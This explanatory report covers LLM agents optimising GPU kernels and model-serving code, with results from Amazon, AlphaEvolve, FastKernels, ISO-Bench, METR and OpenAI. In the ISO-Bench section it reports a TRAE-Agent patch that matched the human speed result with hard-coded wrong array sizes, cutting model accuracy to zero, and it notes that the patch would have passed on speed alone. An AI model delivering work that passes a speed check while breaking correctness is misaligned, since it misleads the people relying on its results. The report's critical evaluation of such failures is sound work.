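The Amazon team concludes that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits this kind of search. Early in the main run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Each agent kept a GPU reserved while the CPU compiled its code and while waiting 12–15 seconds for a command shell to start. After the team moved this work outside the reservation and made some other changes, the system measured 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs.

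A simple formula shows why more agents would not have helped:

```
candidates per hour = min( agents / hours per attempt,
                           GPUs / hours reserved per candidate )
```

Suppose 100 agents each take half an hour per attempt, and each candidate reserves one of ten GPUs for four minutes. The agents could produce 200 candidates an hour, but the GPUs could measure only 150. In Amazon's run, the reserved time per candidate fell by 71%. The same reduction here would let the GPUs measure 517 candidates an hour, so the number of agents would become the limit.

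The 71% reduction alone would raise measuring capacity 3.4 times, close to the observed 3.6, so the explanation fits the figures well. But it applies to the system before the repair. The team never varied the number of agents, and adding agents could help again once measurements are fast enough.

More measurements also bring diminishing gains in kernel speed. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in score, and the first 15% produced 93%. Later attempts mainly affected leaderboard rank.

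### Telling a stalled agent to change direction

The Amazon team also tested two remedies from earlier cases. When it made agents read reference material that had been optional, the final kernels were 2% slower on average over 233 problems, a difference within the noise. Reading material also brought little visible benefit in ARSENAL and AVO.

The other remedy, tested on four stalled runs for three and a half hours, was an instruction to try a structural change. Speeds did not improve, but the agents made almost no structural changes with or without the instruction. The instruction therefore failed to change their behaviour, and the test does not show whether structural changes would have helped. HeyGen had used a similar rule, and a successful rewrite came within a few trials.

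On some of the FlashInfer problems, the team added a stronger intervention, a mode that detects a stall and makes the controller switch designs. With this mode, 78% of the children with a direction moved to a different family of designs, compared with 4% in similar runs without it. A short test with four runs on each side was inconclusive about the effect on speed.

Tests of this size can miss real effects. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) repeated identical agent runs on AMD hardware and calculated that one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect only speed differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times. The threshold depends on the agents and tasks, but four runs per side could easily miss a useful gain of 10 or 20%.

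## From a faster kernel to a faster model

Most of the speedups so far are for single kernels or small groups of them, but users pay for the running time of the whole model. In an early example from May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its evolutionary search system, had made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster by finding a better way to divide the work into tiles. This reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

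From these two numbers, Amdahl's law gives the share *f* of the training time that the kernel took up:

```
total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)
            0.01 = f × (1 − 1/1.23)
               f = 0.053
```

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time. If Google rounded the 1%, the share could be between about 3% and 8%.

Changing how a kernel divides its work into tiles is a micro-optimisation, but it can save a lot of money on a large training run. If a run cost $100 million, a 1% saving would be $1 million.

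According to *FastKernels*, neither AlphaEvolve nor KernelEvolve (Meta's system for writing kernels for several kinds of accelerator) is publicly available. The evidence for what they achieve in production therefore comes from the companies that built them.

### Which kernels take the time

Large language models spend most of their running time in kernels that experts have already tuned. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled seven workloads from three fields. In transformers, the design behind most language models, cuBLAS matrix multiplications and FlashAttention took 80–86% of the time. Generated kernels could realistically improve only the remaining operations, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1% for the whole model. The share of time spent on those operations also shrinks as models get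 larger.

Recommendation models, which choose products or adverts for a user, offered more room. Generated kernels could reach 58.2% of the running time, most of it in a single kernel that looks up embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users and items. On 12 kernels from such models, the generated version beat the baseline in 41.7% of cases, with a median speedup of 1.552. Agarwal and colleagues project a saving of 8.63% for the whole model, which matches a simple product:

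```
58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.63%
```

This product is correct only if the successful kernels account for 41.7% of the reachable time. If one kernel takes most of that time, the result depends mainly on whether that kernel is among the successes. For example, if one kernel took all of the reachable 58.2%, making it 1.552 times as fast would cut the model's total time by 20.7%, while leaving it unchanged would save nothing.

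The 1% estimate for transformers may already be too low, since agents have beaten FlashAttention in several of the cases above. If attention and matrix multiplication took 83% of the running time and both became 3% faster, the total would fall by 2.4%. But matrix multiplication is harder to speed up than attention, and agents have rarely beaten cuBLAS by a clear margin on plain matrix multiplication.

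An agent can therefore waste its effort by choosing the wrong kernel, even if it makes large changes. The numbers below are invented:

| | Share of running time | Speedup of the kernel | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel A, completely redesigned | 2% | 10× | 1.8% |
| Kernel B, slightly tuned | 60% | 1.1× | 5.5% |

Redesigning kernel A is a structural change that makes the kernel much faster, but tuning kernel B speeds up the model more. AutoKernel ranks the kernels at the start, which guards against favouring kernel A because of its large speedup. An agent that works through a benchmark's fixed list of kernels has no such guidance.

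The geometric mean, the usual way of averaging speedups, also hides the problem because it gives every kernel equal weight. Suppose a model spends 95% of its time in one kernel and 5% in another, and an agent makes the second ten times faster but leaves the first unchanged. The geometric mean speedup of the two kernels is 3.16, but the whole model runs only 1.05 times as fast.

### FastKernels: testing kernels inside complete models

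*FastKernels* measures both kinds of speedup for the same kernels. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures for text, images, video, sound, robotics and other uses. They consist of 108 single operations (Level 1), 155 fused operations (Level 2), 74 layers or larger blocks (Level 3) and the 47 complete models (Level 4).

The baselines are kernels that production software uses, such as those in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Each task has the same interface as the production module that the new kernel would replace, so an engineer can copy a finished kernel into that software. To make the tests realistic, the harness runs complete models on real requests and records the input shapes each kernel receives. On one set of models, it reduced 12.4 million calls to 582 test cases.

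On a B200, five agents optimised about 130 kernels from 11 of the models. Two of them, KDA and AKO, were designed for long kernel projects, and teams had used both in the FlashInfer contest. Claude Code and Codex ran as ordinary coding agents. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, is a small model trained to write kernels. The five agents ran for about 6,900 hours in total.

The kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the baseline then went into the complete models. The harness tested them in several steps:

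1. It ran the model with the production kernels.
2. It ran the same version again from a fresh start, to see how much the output varies by itself.
3. It swapped in the agent's kernels and ran real requests.
4. If the model crashed or its output was badly wrong, it removed the kernel responsible and tried again.
5. It timed the first version that worked.

The second step is necessary because even two correct runs of a language model can produce different texts. A tiny rounding difference may change one token, and every later token depends on it. The harness therefore gives both versions the same preceding text and counts how often they choose a different next token. With *d* for this difference and *g* for the normal variation, each request gets a correctness score:

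```
score = 1                          if d ≤ g
        (0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g)      if g < d < 0.5
        0                          if d ≥ 0.5
```

A model passes if its average score is at least 0.9. Other kinds of model are judged by other measures of difference, such as the overlap between the boxes that an object detector draws.

The table gives geometric mean speedups over the production kernels. The column for complete models combines throughput (how much work the model does per second) and latency (how long one request takes), and covers only the models that passed.

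| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Complete models | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 1.15× | 7 of 11 |
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 1.13× | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 1.09× | 6 of 11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 0.98× | 9 of 11 |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 0.96× | 5 of 11 |

In a second round, the agents rewrote their Level 2 and Level 3 kernels to run on top of their own finished lower-level kernels. This raised AKO's result for complete models to 1.25, the highest in the study. Most of that gain was in latency, which improved by a factor of 1.44, while throughput rose by 8%. An operator who wants to serve as many users as possible per GPU would therefore see a much smaller improvement than 1.25.

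Results for individual models differed widely from the averages. The best were 2.2 times the production speed for YOLOv10, an object detector, and 1.7 times for OpenFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. For language models running on vLLM, all the results were within 6% of the production kernels. Some models became slower. GLA, a language model with a different kind of attention, ran at 0.74 times its normal throughput with Codex's kernels, although each of those kernels had at least matched the baseline when tested alone.

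### Why so much of the speedup disappeared

Part of the loss follows from Amdahl's law and the equal weighting of kernels, because the complete models gained most where the rewritten kernels took most of the time. But many of the kernels never made it into a working model at all. Of the 110 combinations of agent, round and model, only 22 ran correctly with all of the agent's kernels in place. Where the harness could identify the cause of a failure, the reasons were:

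| Reason for removing a kernel | Cases |
|---|---|
| Crashed on inputs that the kernel test had not included | 127 |
| Did not work with the compiler | 84 |
| Gave wrong output | 27 |
| Could not be loaded | 4 |
| Never finished | 3 |

The compiler failures show that a correct kernel can still be unusable. Production software often passes the whole model through PyTorch's compiler, which has to trace what each part does. Some of the agents' embedding kernels called C++ code directly, which the compiler could not trace. Other kernels assumed a fixed batch size, but the number of requests a server handles at once keeps changing.

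Wrong output was less common but harder to catch. One set of kernels passed every isolated test but made the image generator FLUX produce textures instead of pictures.

The success rate of 22 out of 110 models understates how reliable the individual kernels were, because each model received about 14 kernels on average and one bad kernel was enough to spoil the result. If kernels fail independently, a failure rate of 11% per kernel leaves 20% of the models working. In practice, the harness removed 16% of the kernels for a known reason.

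Kernels can also fail when combined. When the agents' Level 3 kernels ran on top of the same agents' lower-level kernels, 26 of 71 gave wrong results, although each had been correct on top of the production versions. Speedups can shrink too. On its own, Claude Code's version of the main part of YOLOv10 was 30.3 times as fast as the baseline, but it was only 7.2 times as fast when combined with the agent's other kernels. Rewriting the higher-level kernels in order, as in the second round, produced 80 correct and fast Level 3 kernels across the five agents, compared with 45 when the agents had written each one separately.

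However, the agents received only the isolated kernel test, so they could not see a crash in the complete model and repair it, which a coding agent can often do quickly. The study shows that an isolated test is a poor guide to what works in production, but it probably understates what the same agents could do if they could test the complete model as they worked.

KDA's results suggest that a more careful process can make up for some of this. KDA and Claude Code both use Claude Opus 5, but KDA first writes a plan and then has GPT-5.6 Sol review each version. Its kernels were no faster than Claude Code's in isolation, but they worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in six. *FastKernels* credits the harness for the difference. However, KDA used about 22 billion tokens over the two rounds and Claude Code about 8 billion, so some of the advantage may come from using more tokens.

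The production baseline also improves over time. Ordinary updates to vLLM between March and July 2026 raised the median model's throughput on the B200 by 7%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, became 2.8 times as fast, mainly because vLLM's support for its 4-bit number format on the new GPUs had matured. A gain of a few percent from an agent's kernel can therefore disappear within months unless somebody keeps the kernel up to date.

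Software that few engineers have worked on has much more room for improvement. When the researchers reimplemented the 47 models for the benchmark, their language models ran about as fast as the production versions, but their version of Pi0, which controls robots, had 3.09 times the throughput of the original. A team seeking the largest gain from an agent may do better to start with a model like Pi0 than with a popular language model.

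### ISO-Bench: the right code and a failed fix

Kernels are only one part of a program that serves a model. The program also schedules requests, manages memory and prepares data on the CPU, and any of these can be the bottleneck. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can fix such bottlenecks in real software. They collected 54 optimisations that developers had made to vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving language models. For each task, the agent received the code from just before the change and a description of the bottleneck, and had two hours on an H100 to produce its own fix.

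Nangia and colleagues scored each attempt in two ways. First, they used the benchmark from the original change to compare the agent's version with the human one, measuring either throughput or the time until the first token appeared, depending on the task. An attempt counted as successful if it was no more than 5% worse than the human version. They then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare the two sets of edits and judge whether the agent had worked on the same or closely related code.

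They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5, and the open-source TRAE-Agent with each of the two models. The table adds up the results of all four:

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 156 | 60 |
| Worked on the right code | 126 (81%) | 57 (95%) |
| Of these, did not match the human result | 82 (65%) | 16 (28%) |
| Worked on the wrong code | 30 (19%) | 3 (5%) |
| Of these, matched the human result anyway | 12 | 3 |

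The agents usually worked in the right place, but on vLLM nearly two thirds of those attempts failed. Nangia and colleagues conclude that agents understand the problem and mainly have trouble carrying out the solution.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the task had already described the bottleneck. Finding the matching code takes some understanding, but much less than working out from a profile why a server is slow. In the llama.cpp and HeyGen runs, the agents had to diagnose the problem themselves, and both wasted their early or middle trials on edits that could not help much.

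The failure rate is also hard to interpret because it includes both code that crashed and code that ran faster than the original but was still more than 5% behind the human version. A patch that achieved half of the possible gain could count as a failure, even though a developer might be happy to have it.

The best fix can be far from the kernel's arithmetic. In one task, TRAE-Agent had to reduce the CPU's work around FlashAttention in vLLM. It moved some array-reshaping code out of the attention call, as the human developer had done, and throughput rose by 21%. An agent that could edit only the attention kernel would have missed this fix, much as KernelSeek's agent at first missed the delay before each launch.

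TRAE-Agent changed the wrong code but still made the language model Bamba-9B as fast as the human version did. However, its patch contained fixed array sizes that were wrong for the model, and the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 32% to 0%. The patch would have passed on speed alone, so the researchers also checked accuracy for every fast result.

The software around the model made a large difference, but which agent did better depended on the codebase. With the same Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code succeeded on the right code in 46% of the vLLM tasks and TRAE-Agent in 28%. On SGLang, Claude Code succeeded in 27% and TRAE-Agent in 80%. There were only 15 SGLang tasks, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. Claude Code tended to find its own solutions, while TRAE-Agent stayed closer to the human ones, which seems to have worked better on SGLang.

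The benchmark leaves out the largest structural changes because its selection process removed every change that touched ten or more files. Redesigning how a server schedules requests or manages memory often requires changing more files than that. The tasks also come from public code, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data.

ISO-Bench dates from February 2026, and the two models it tested are now more than a year old. FastKernels used much newer models and found a similar gap between plausible optimisations and ones that work in production, though its agents had no access to the final test. ISO-Bench's agents could run the server and measure its speed, so a lack of feedback cannot fully explain their failures.

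### Why two reports from November 2026 can both be right

Two reports appear to disagree about how good current agents are at this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days earlier, estimates that the company's own agents complete only 25% of tasks that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

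The agents were unusually weak at serving code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs. Across all research tasks, the agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, so the agents are improving quickly.

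METR compares an agent's result with a person's, whereas OpenAI counts how often an agent finishes a task without human help. An agent could write faster code than most engineers and still need somebody to answer one question before the code is ready to use. Engineers also ask their colleagues for help, so a rate of 25% does not mean a person working alone would have done better.

The tasks differ too, because optimisation tasks usually have an automatic score, and METR's results were much weaker on tasks without one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

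Serving code falls between the two. Its speed is easy to measure, but the code also has to work with the compiler, the scheduler, every model the company serves and whatever requests arrive. If an agent met each of five independent requirements 76% of the time, it would meet all five only 25% of the time.

FastKernels shows the same contrast within a single agent. Claude Code beat the production kernels on 42 of 47 single operations, which fits METR's finding. Yet its full set of kernels ran correctly in only 2 of the 11 complete models, which is closer to OpenAI's 25%. Failures in OpenAI's tasks may have different causes, since those tasks cover much more than kernels, but the comparison shows that METR's and OpenAI's results do not contradict each other.

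METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial from the end of November in which people worked with agents on a whole program. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The score was the script's total running time, so a faster kernel counted only as far as it made the whole script faster.

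Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the speed that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The newer model made them about 1.8 times as productive on a task where they also had to choose the right target. The trial was only a pilot and had no group working without AI, so it does not separate the agents' contribution from that of the people directing them.
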